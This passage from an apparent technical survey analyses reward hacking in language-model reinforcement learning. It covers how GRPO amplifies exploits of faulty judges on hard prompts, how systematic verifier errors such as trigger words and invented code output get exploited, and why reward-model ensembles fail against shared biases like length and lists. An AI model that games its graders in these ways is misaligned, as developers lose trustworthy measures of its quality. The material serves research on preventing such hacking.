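Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their prompts. Each pair had one run on easy problems, which the original policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, and one on hard problems, which it had solved in one or two. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern outputs in both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard prompts.

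The difference comes largely from how GRPO calculates advantages. Let $q$ be the share of a group's outputs that the judge accepts. In a group of eight, the advantages of an accepted and a rejected output are

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{7q}{8(1-q)}}$$

The factor of 7/8 appears because the training software divides by seven instead of eight when it estimates the variance, which makes these advantages slightly smaller than in the earlier examples. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. The table shows what this means for a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time:

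| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage when accepted | +1.87 | +0.70 |
| Advantage when rejected | −0.47 | −1.25 |
| Average advantage of the pattern | +0.94 | −0.08 |

On hard prompts, the pattern earns a reward three times as often as the policy's usual answers, so training reinforces it strongly. On easy prompts, genuine attempts succeed slightly more often than the pattern, so training discourages it.

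A pattern therefore gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. In the first example, if the judge accepted 20% of all outputs, the frequent pattern would have an average advantage of zero and the rare one would overtake it. The frequent pattern keeps its lead only if the overall acceptance rate is below about 14%. Similarly, in one of the runs with a blocked pattern, the pattern with the highest exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the policy's average of 26%, and it never took hold.

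Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would reduce the effect of difficulty but not eliminate it. An accepted output would still be about 0.8 above the group average on hard prompts and only 0.33 to 0.39 above it on easy ones. The two sets of prompts also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in exploitation.

Deng and colleagues found a related effect in coding, where ordering the prompts from easy to hard made hacking dominate earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that late in such a run, correct programs are too rare to compete with the hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games without any further training, and found that most cheated more often as the games got harder. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower hacking rates on a difficult coding benchmark than on an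 easier one, and attributes this to cheating also being harder on the difficult benchmark.

### Random and systematic errors

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the grader makes it repeatedly on the same kind of output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes random from systematic errors. A random error is equally likely on every wrong output, or on every correct one. A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or output, such as its format or a particular word.

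Random errors are easier to correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier as a channel with a fixed false-positive rate $\rho_0$ and false-negative rate $\rho_1$. The average proxy reward of an output is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^*$$

Their "backward" correction reverses this by replacing each reward with

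$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

For the judge described earlier, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, an acceptance becomes a reward of 1.32 and a rejection becomes a reward of −0.67. The average reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, although any single reward is still noisy.

In GRPO, this correction has to come after the group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction, which reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. A small language model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

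Even without a correction, random errors often leave the direction of learning intact. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a simplified policy and found that the direction depends on the sign of

$$J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$$

The policy improves if $J$ is positive, meaning the verifier is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. In theory, a smaller positive $J$ only slows learning, but training runs have a limited length. Policies trained with $J=0.3$ scored 14.6 to 16.0 on coding tasks, against 20.8 with accurate rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that a gap in accuracy remained even with substantially more compute.

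*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The best unit-test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.851 when both error rates rose from 5% to 40%. But the best score was still 0.781 with both rates at 50%, where verdicts carry no information about correctness. Much of the score probably did not depend on the verdicts, which makes the loss at 40% more serious than it looks. Most of these results come from a single random seed.

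The corrections assume that error rates stay fixed, but they can rise if the policy learns to trigger an error. Suppose the only wrong answers a judge accepts are those containing a certain phrase, which make up 1% of wrong answers at the start. A correction for a 1% false-positive rate would barely change the reward. If the policy then learned to use the phrase every time, the judge would accept all its wrong answers.

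Egashira and colleagues produced this kind of failure by adding errors to an accurate verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, for example, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving.

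Halving the range of accepted answers so that they could be wrong in only one direction lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse policies, so the initial rate was a poor guide to the damage. When a particular word triggered the verifier's errors, the outcome depended on what else the policy did when it used that word. Accuracy was 85.6% with the accurate verifier. It levelled off at 64.3% with a trigger word that appeared alongside mostly sound reasoning, and fell to 0.6% with another that led the policy to write code and make up the code's output.

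Gupta and Joshi found no test of whether Cai and colleagues' corrections work when the policy can exploit the false positives. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proposes another correction, but it also treats errors as random flips. These methods help against noise, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent reward hacking.

### All-or-nothing rewards can also be exploited

Cai and colleagues note that many developers reduce rewards to 0 or 1 to make them harder to hack. Binary rewards rule out enormous errors, but every judge that Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited gave pass-or-fail verdicts. Capping the reward offers little protection under GRPO. If an exploit is the only accepted output in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5, whether a pass is worth 1 point or 100.

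All-or-nothing checks can also accept a large share of wrong outputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured false-positive rates of 9% to 18% for public code tests and 44% to 65% for checks on logic puzzles. For a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems, the rate was 87% to 91%. We can't tell from these rates alone whether a policy will exploit the errors. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which weak code tests raised the training reward, but wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

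When a policy exploits such a check, a rising reward can hide it. Suppose the share of outputs that the check accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, but correct outputs fall from 45% to 42% of the total. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that this process can reinforce itself, because wrong outputs influence the update more as they make up more of the accepted ones.

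Developers can look for such flaws before training by sampling the policy and checking the outputs the grader accepts with a different method. In Lyu and colleagues' setting, 4,000 samples were enough to find every pattern the model could learn to exploit. A pattern missing from all 4,000 would almost certainly have an exposure below 0.2, about a tenth of the level at which exploitation began. Developers would have to repeat the check during training, because a pattern too rare to find at first can become common later.

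## Ensembles in theory: errors that cancel and errors that are shared

An ensemble should make reward hacking harder because an output that one reward model overrates must still score well with the others. This argument has three premises: the members make different mistakes, the combined score is low for outputs that only some members overrate, and both of these stay true as training changes the policy's outputs. An ensemble's protection depends on how far each premise holds.

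### Four rules for combining scores

Let $r_1,\dots,r_J$ be the scores that the $J$ members of an ensemble give to one output. The simplest rule is to take their mean, $\bar r$. The median is the middle score, and the minimum is the lowest. A fourth rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

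Here $s$ measures how much the members disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts a multiple of the variance $s^2$. Doubling every score doubles $\bar r$ and $s$ but quadruples $s^2$, so the right $\lambda$ for a variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores.

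Suppose two reward models disagree about output A but agree that output B is passable:

| | Output A | Output B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 0.5 | A |
| Model 2 | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | −1 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus 0.2 standard deviations | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |

With only two members, the median equals the mean, and the minimum equals the mean minus one standard deviation. Adding a third member can break both equalities. If it also scored A at −1, the median for A would drop to −1 but the mean only to 0.33.

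If model 1 is wrong about A, the minimum prevents the policy from exploiting the mistake, but if model 2 is wrong, the minimum rejects the better answer. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not a cautious rule, because one faulty member can raise it, limited only by how high that member's scores go. If the faulty model in the earlier example of an off-topic reply had given +9 instead of +2, the mean would have risen from −0.4 to +1, while the minimum would have stayed at −1. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate each output, even if that member differs from one output to the next.

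Combining scores cautiously, by taking the median or minimum instead of the mean, can make the result noisier. If five members' errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the variance of the combined error is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The minimum is also too low by about 1.16 on average, but this bias is the same for every output, so it does not affect the ranking. Under these conditions the mean ranks outputs best, and the minimum is worth using only if large overestimates by single members are the main danger.

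### Why the scores need a common zero point

Bradley-Terry training allows all of a reward model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a constant, which can differ between models. Suppose 10 were added to both of model 2's scores in the table. Model 2 would still score B higher by the same margin, and the mean would still put A ahead by 0.5. But the minimum would now equal model 1's scores, 3 for A and 0.5 for B, so its ranking would reverse because of a constant that the preference data can't determine. With more members, the median has the same problem, since it tends to follow the model with the middle constant.

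To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

A small $\eta$ is enough to fix the constant. Reward models that learn from labels on single outputs, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need this because their scores already have a fixed zero. Standardising each model's scores over a whole dataset is not a full substitute, because the constants can still differ from prompt to prompt (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*).

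Preference data can also leave a constant undetermined within a single prompt. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe raters who compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. A reward model could then add any constant to the rewards of all the step-by-step answers and still fit every comparison. This could change which answer scores highest, so even the ensemble's mean reward could rank the answers wrongly. The penalty above would pull each group's average reward towards zero, as if the two groups were equally good. If they aren't, every member of the ensemble would make the same mistake.

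### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

To see how much averaging helps, write each score as the true reward plus an error, $r_j = r^* + e_j$. Suppose each error averages zero over the policy's outputs and has variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

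$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

Independent errors would give $\sigma^2/J$. The correlated ensemble is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent members, called the effective number:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

As $J$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 5 members | 20 members | Upper limit |
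|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members can never raise that above 2. At a correlation of 0.25, five members are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. Developers therefore gain more from making the members different than from adding more of the same kind. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

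Correlated errors also make taking the minimum score less effective. The minimum is too high only when every member overrates the output. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens 1 time in 32 with five members and about once in a million with twenty. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it happens 1 time in 6 with five members and 1 time in 21 with twenty.

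### A case where the minimum provably works

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ensemble based on the minimum can prevent over-optimisation. Its method, PEPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm. PEPO divides the preference pairs into $L$ non-overlapping parts and trains one policy on each. The final policy produces each output roughly in proportion to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it.

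The proof covers finite lists of prompts and responses. With enough members, the ensemble is very unlikely to overstate how much better a response is than the average response in the data. The final policy can then perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if they barely cover other responses. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee because it can favour a response that looks good only for lack of data about it.

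For $X$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each, and a failure probability of $\delta$, the proof requires

$$L \geq \tfrac{7}{2}\log\frac{XA^2}{\delta}$$

With 100 prompts, 10 responses each and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 43 members. Extra members do harm because each member then learns from fewer pairs, and the bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to $L$. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest ensemble that is cautious enough. In their experiments with language models, two or three members were enough.

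The guarantee depends on the assumption that people's choices follow the true reward through the Bradley-Terry model. The only errors then come from having too few comparisons, and training the members on separate data makes those errors independent. If the labellers favoured long answers regardless of quality, every part of the data would contain the same preference, and all the members would learn it.

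### How much a search can inflate the score

The variance of the mean error describes a typical output, but reward hacking concerns the outputs that optimisation selects. Suppose a system samples $K$ outputs and returns the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab bound how far that score overstates the true reward on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \leq \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the mean error, provided that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with that variance. Formally, this requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\bar e}] \leq e^{t^2v/2}$ for every number $t$.

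The proof is short. The selected output's error can't exceed the largest error among the $K$ outputs, $\max_k \bar e_k$. For any positive $t$, the exponential of $t$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all $K$ errors. Taking averages and logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \leq \frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e_k}\big] \leq \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

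The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

The table compares three graders at $K = 16$, where each member's error has variance 1. The last two columns are exact averages, assuming errors and true rewards are normally distributed and the true rewards also have variance 1.

| Grader | $v$ | Bound | Average overstatement | True reward of selected output |
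|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five models, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Five independent models | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.61 |

A perfect grader would select outputs with an average true reward of 1.77. The five correlated models close 29% of the gap between one model and a perfect grader, while the five independent ones close 70%. The bound is loose because it must also cover less favourable cases. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

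The bound also shows how much more search an ensemble allows for the same bound on error. It depends on the product $v\log K$, so dividing the variance by $J_{\text{eff}}$ lets the number of outputs rise from $K$ to $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ before the bound returns to its old value. With one model, the bound is 2.35 at 16 outputs. It reaches the same value at about 100 outputs with the five correlated models and at about a million with the five independent ones.

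### What disagreement leaves out

It is tempting to use disagreement as a warning sign, since members that contradict one another can't all be right. To see what it measures, split each error into a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_j$ that belongs to one member, so that $e_j = c + u_j$. Suppose these parts are independent of one another and the scores have a common zero point. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

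The shared part of the error is missing from the second formula because it raises each member's score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels when the scores are compared with the mean. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces.

An ensemble whose members disagree more can be more accurate. For example, if five members each have an error variance of 1 and half of that variance is shared, the mean error has a variance of 0.6 and the average disagreement $s^2$ is 0.4. If none of the variance is shared, the disagreement rises to 0.8 while the variance of the mean error falls to 0.2.

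The four rules can't remove the shared part of the error either. Adding $c$ to every member's score adds $c$ to the mean, the median and the minimum, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The combined score can fall where the members disagree, as the second premise requires, but this doesn't protect against errors they share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) proves a related limit for panels of judges that all respond to how plausible an answer looks.

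Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the outputs for each prompt, and define an alternative true reward and alternative errors:

$$r^{*\prime} = r^* + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

Then $r^{*\prime} + e_j' = r^* + e_j = r_j$ for every member. Both versions produce the same scores, so the disagreement and every other statistic computed from those scores also match, but their shared errors differ by $h$. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which version is correct.

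Suppose five reward models all give a two-page answer one point more than a one-paragraph answer. The longer answer may be better by one point, or the models may share a bias towards length. Adding more models with the same bias would not show which explanation is right. Developers can't calculate the effective number of models from the scores alone, because scores correlate when the models are right as well as when they share an error.

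### What an outside check must satisfy

To separate the two explanations, we need either an assumption about the shared error or evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a verifier's output or a human rating. We can write the outside measurement as $\tilde q = r^* + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its error. Subtracting $\tilde q$ from a member's score gives $e_j - \eta$ instead of the true error $e_j$.

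If $\eta$ is independent of the members' errors and has variance $\tau^2$, it adds $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of the mean error but leaves disagreement unchanged. Noise in the check therefore looks exactly like an error that the members share. Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, and the outside measurement's error also has variance 1. The members' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5 and the ensemble an effective number of 1.67, although the true values are 0 and 5.

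An outside check that shares the members' bias has the opposite effect. If its error is exactly $c$, subtracting it leaves only $u_j$, so the measurement misses the shared error. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences could hide a bias this way. Afrin and Shihab used a single separate reward model as the check for their estimate of 1.5, so the true effective number could be higher or lower.

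Two outside measurements can remove the noise. If their errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent of each other and of the members' errors, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. With an outside error variance of 1, the estimate of this true variance was 1.626 from a single check and 0.623 from two checks together.

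The independence condition is harder to meet with real graders. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of checks, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two language models may share errors even if they come from different companies. When they used two reward models from different families as outside checks, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measurements of the same quality with independent errors should correlate positively, so at least one of the models was unsuitable for the open-ended prompts.

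A guarantee also requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived an upper limit on the error variance that holds with high probability when scores lie within a fixed range. With 80 pairs of outputs, the limit's allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017. Reducing the allowance to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

### What more members converge to

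Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied how the best policy for an ensemble changes as the ensemble grows. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from one training procedure, for example the same data and base model with a new random seed. Let $R_J$ be the mean score of $J$ such models, and let $m$ be the average score that the procedure would give over infinitely many runs. For any reward $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. If all scores are bounded, then

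$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{R_J}}[r^*] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}[r^*]$$

and the average difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{J}$. If the procedure is unbiased, so that $m = r^*$, the ensemble's policy approaches the policy that is optimal for the true reward. If all the members share a bias, it approaches the policy that is optimal for the biased score.

The proof has two steps. First, the mean of $J$ independent draws differs from $m$ by a typical amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{J}$. Second, Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the optimal policies for two similar rewards differ in true reward by at most a constant times the typical distance between the two rewards.

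For scores between −1 and 1, that constant can be as large as $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. The theorem therefore shows what an ensemble approaches as it grows, but not how many members a developer needs.

An error of size $\delta$ in the reward multiplies an output's odds under the optimal policy by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. If only one of five members overrates an output by 0.5, the mean is too high by 0.1 and the odds are 2.7 times what they should be. If all five overrate it by 0.5, the odds are 148 times what they should be.

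When the shared bias is large enough, adding models to the ensemble makes it more likely to rank the worse answer first. Suppose a padded answer is worth one point less than a concise one. Each model scores the concise answer correctly but overrates the padded one by a shared amount, plus its own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance that the concise answer gets the higher mean score.

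| Shared bias | 1 model | 5 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 87% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 13% | 1% |

With a bias of 0.5, the concise answer still scores higher on average, and adding members makes the correct ranking more reliable. With a bias of 1.5, a single model sometimes ranks the answers correctly by chance, and averaging makes that less likely. New random seeds can't change $m$, but different preference data, labellers or base models might, because the ensemble would then sample from a broader procedure whose biases may partly cancel.

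The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. They did not test ensembles in these experiments.

### When training moves the policy

The remaining premise is that the members keep making different mistakes as the policy changes. Selecting outputs by their mean score works against this because it favors errors that the members share. In the example with five members and a correlation of 0.5, the mean error has a variance of 0.6, of which 0.5 is shared. If the errors are normally distributed, shared error makes up about five-sixths of the selected output's overstatement, compared with half for a single model. The ensemble reduces the total overstatement, but most of what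 remains does not show up as disagreement among the members.

The members of an ensemble may also err in the same direction on unfamiliar outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. They suggest that training moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

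Rising disagreement among reward models does not necessarily stop a policy from exploiting an error they share. Suppose extra pages add nothing to an answer's quality, but five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per page. The models disagree more as the answer gets longer, yet the minimum still rises by 0.8 points per page and the mean minus one standard deviation by 0.86. The variance penalty of Coste and colleagues grows with the square of the length, so it eventually outgrows the rise in the mean. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined score would start to fall after 50 pages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average reward from four language models kept rising as training continued, while accuracy fell.

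Afrin and Shihab extend their search bound to cases where each new output depends on the scores of earlier ones. The bound still holds if, whatever the search has found so far, the next error averages zero and large errors remain as unlikely as before. They warn that training can break this condition by moving the policy towards outputs that the ensemble members score inaccurately.

A low measured correlation at the start doesn't rule this out. Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, except that all five overrate one output in 1,000 by 10 points. The average correlation is 0.09 and the effective number is 3.7. The variance of the mean error is 0.3, so the bound for 1,000 outputs gives a maximum overstatement of 2.0. But 63% of batches of 1,000 contain at least one of the overrated outputs, and one of these would almost always score highest, with an overstatement of about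 10. The bound fails because such large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. A developer who checked 500 outputs before training would miss the flaw about 61% of the time. The shared error would then become common if the policy learned to produce such outputs.

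## Ensembles of preference-trained reward models: the experiments

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether the members of an ensemble make different mistakes, mostly using models that are small by current standards. In most experiments, the members learned from the same preference data and differed only in their random seeds.

### Disagreement as a guide to error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to use an ensemble to reduce the number of human labels needed. If the members disagree about which of two summaries is better, a human label for that pair should improve them more than a label for a random pair. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, with its own randomly initialized final layer, and was trained on its own random half of the data.

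Choosing pairs by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. After 4,096 labels, reward models with 417 million parameters were about equally accurate either way. Gleave and Irving note that Christiano and colleagues used a similar method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, where it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

To find the cause, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and checked whether the members disagreed more where the ensemble's predictions were less accurate. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the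 same pretrained model, although starting from that model also lets each member learn from little data.

The weak correlation doesn't prove this explanation. If the members' errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large for every pair, disagreement would be unrelated to the size of the average error, so even an ideal ensemble would fail this test. The experiments are evidence against using disagreement as a warning sign, but they involved no policy training, so they don't show whether a combined score makes a better reward.

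### Strong results with synthetic labels

In 2023, Coste and colleagues used ensembles as the reward itself and got much better results. A gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on its choices. In one version of the data, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained the five members of each ensemble on identical data, including any reversed labels, and varied only the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

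The first test used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 outputs and reward models of 44 million parameters. Compared with the average single model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented over-optimisation with both clean and noisy labels. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

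These percentages are hard to interpret because a preference-trained gold model has an arbitrary zero point, so win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the output the ensemble selected had a higher gold score than the one a single model selected on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the ensemble's win rate was 72% using the mean and 74% using the variance penalty.

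In PPO training without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. The ensembles' results remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels.

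Combining the ensemble's rewards conservatively, rather than averaging them, mattered more in PPO than in best-of-$n$. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, policies trained on the mean reward beat those trained on a single reward model on only 51% of prompts, while policies trained with the variance penalty did so on 59%. With the largest reward models, the figures were 56% and 63%.

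The ensemble members made different mistakes in these experiments. When PPO optimised their mean score under noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors that only some members made. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. Single models also differed in how easily the policy could exploit them, and their loss on held-out data did not predict this. The model with the highest loss showed no over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling, while others with lower losses did.

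Policies with a higher gold reward could still make obvious errors. One prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself much less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

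### Different pretraining or different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, compared two sources of diversity among reward models: the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text that each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. The first two used human preference labels, and the third used a dataset for judging whether one text follows from another.

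The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on the outputs that optimisation selected. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, a typical Reddit summary had an average score of 0.67. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 under the model used to choose it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. Rescoring with the same-pretraining models therefore revealed only about half as much overstatement as rescoring with the different-pretraining models. Neither comparison would reveal an error common to all 25 models.

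Diverse pretraining also improved the ensembles. The table gives the share of prompts for which the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary output of the original policy, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members and used their mean score.

| Parameters per reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
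| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Reward model size mattered at least as much as ensembling. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% and 85.3%), despite having more parameters in total. Five 220-million-parameter models did clearly worse than one 770-million-parameter model. A developer with a fixed budget for scoring outputs might do better with one larger reward model than with an ensemble of smaller ones. But developers can combine the two methods, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every size they tried.

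The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for summarisation with the smallest models. For the largest models with different pretraining, taking the minimum gave a win rate of 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for the mean.

Reinforcement learning applied more optimization pressure to the ensembles than best-of-$n$ did. The next table shows the gold reward for Reddit summaries under a stronger KL penalty ($\beta=0.03$) and a weaker one ($\beta=0.01$).

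| Reward | 770 million, $\beta=0.03$ | 770 million, $\beta=0.01$ | 220 million, $\beta=0.03$ | 220 million, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Different pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With the medium-sized models, weakening the penalty lowered the gold reward except when the ensemble members had different pretraining. With the smallest models, it lowered the gold reward in every case. Ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models did about equally well with either kind of diversity at $\beta=0.01$ (2.36 and 2.37), and much better than a single model (1.73).

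Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as a second judge. Ensembles again beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the first judge's, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from the original.

### Errors that the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that ensembles had failed to prevent. In the conversation task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. After training, about 50% of replies were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

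Rewarding news summaries for consistency with the article made them shorter and removed most of the numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble favored these changes, and ensembles helped only slightly on this task.

A change in style is not always reward hacking. Some users may prefer lists, and the researchers didn't measure how much each change affected quality. But the outputs had moved far from anything in the preference data, and PaLM 2's lower win rates show that some of this movement made them worse. The ensembles didn't prevent this, even though they were built from five pretrained models.

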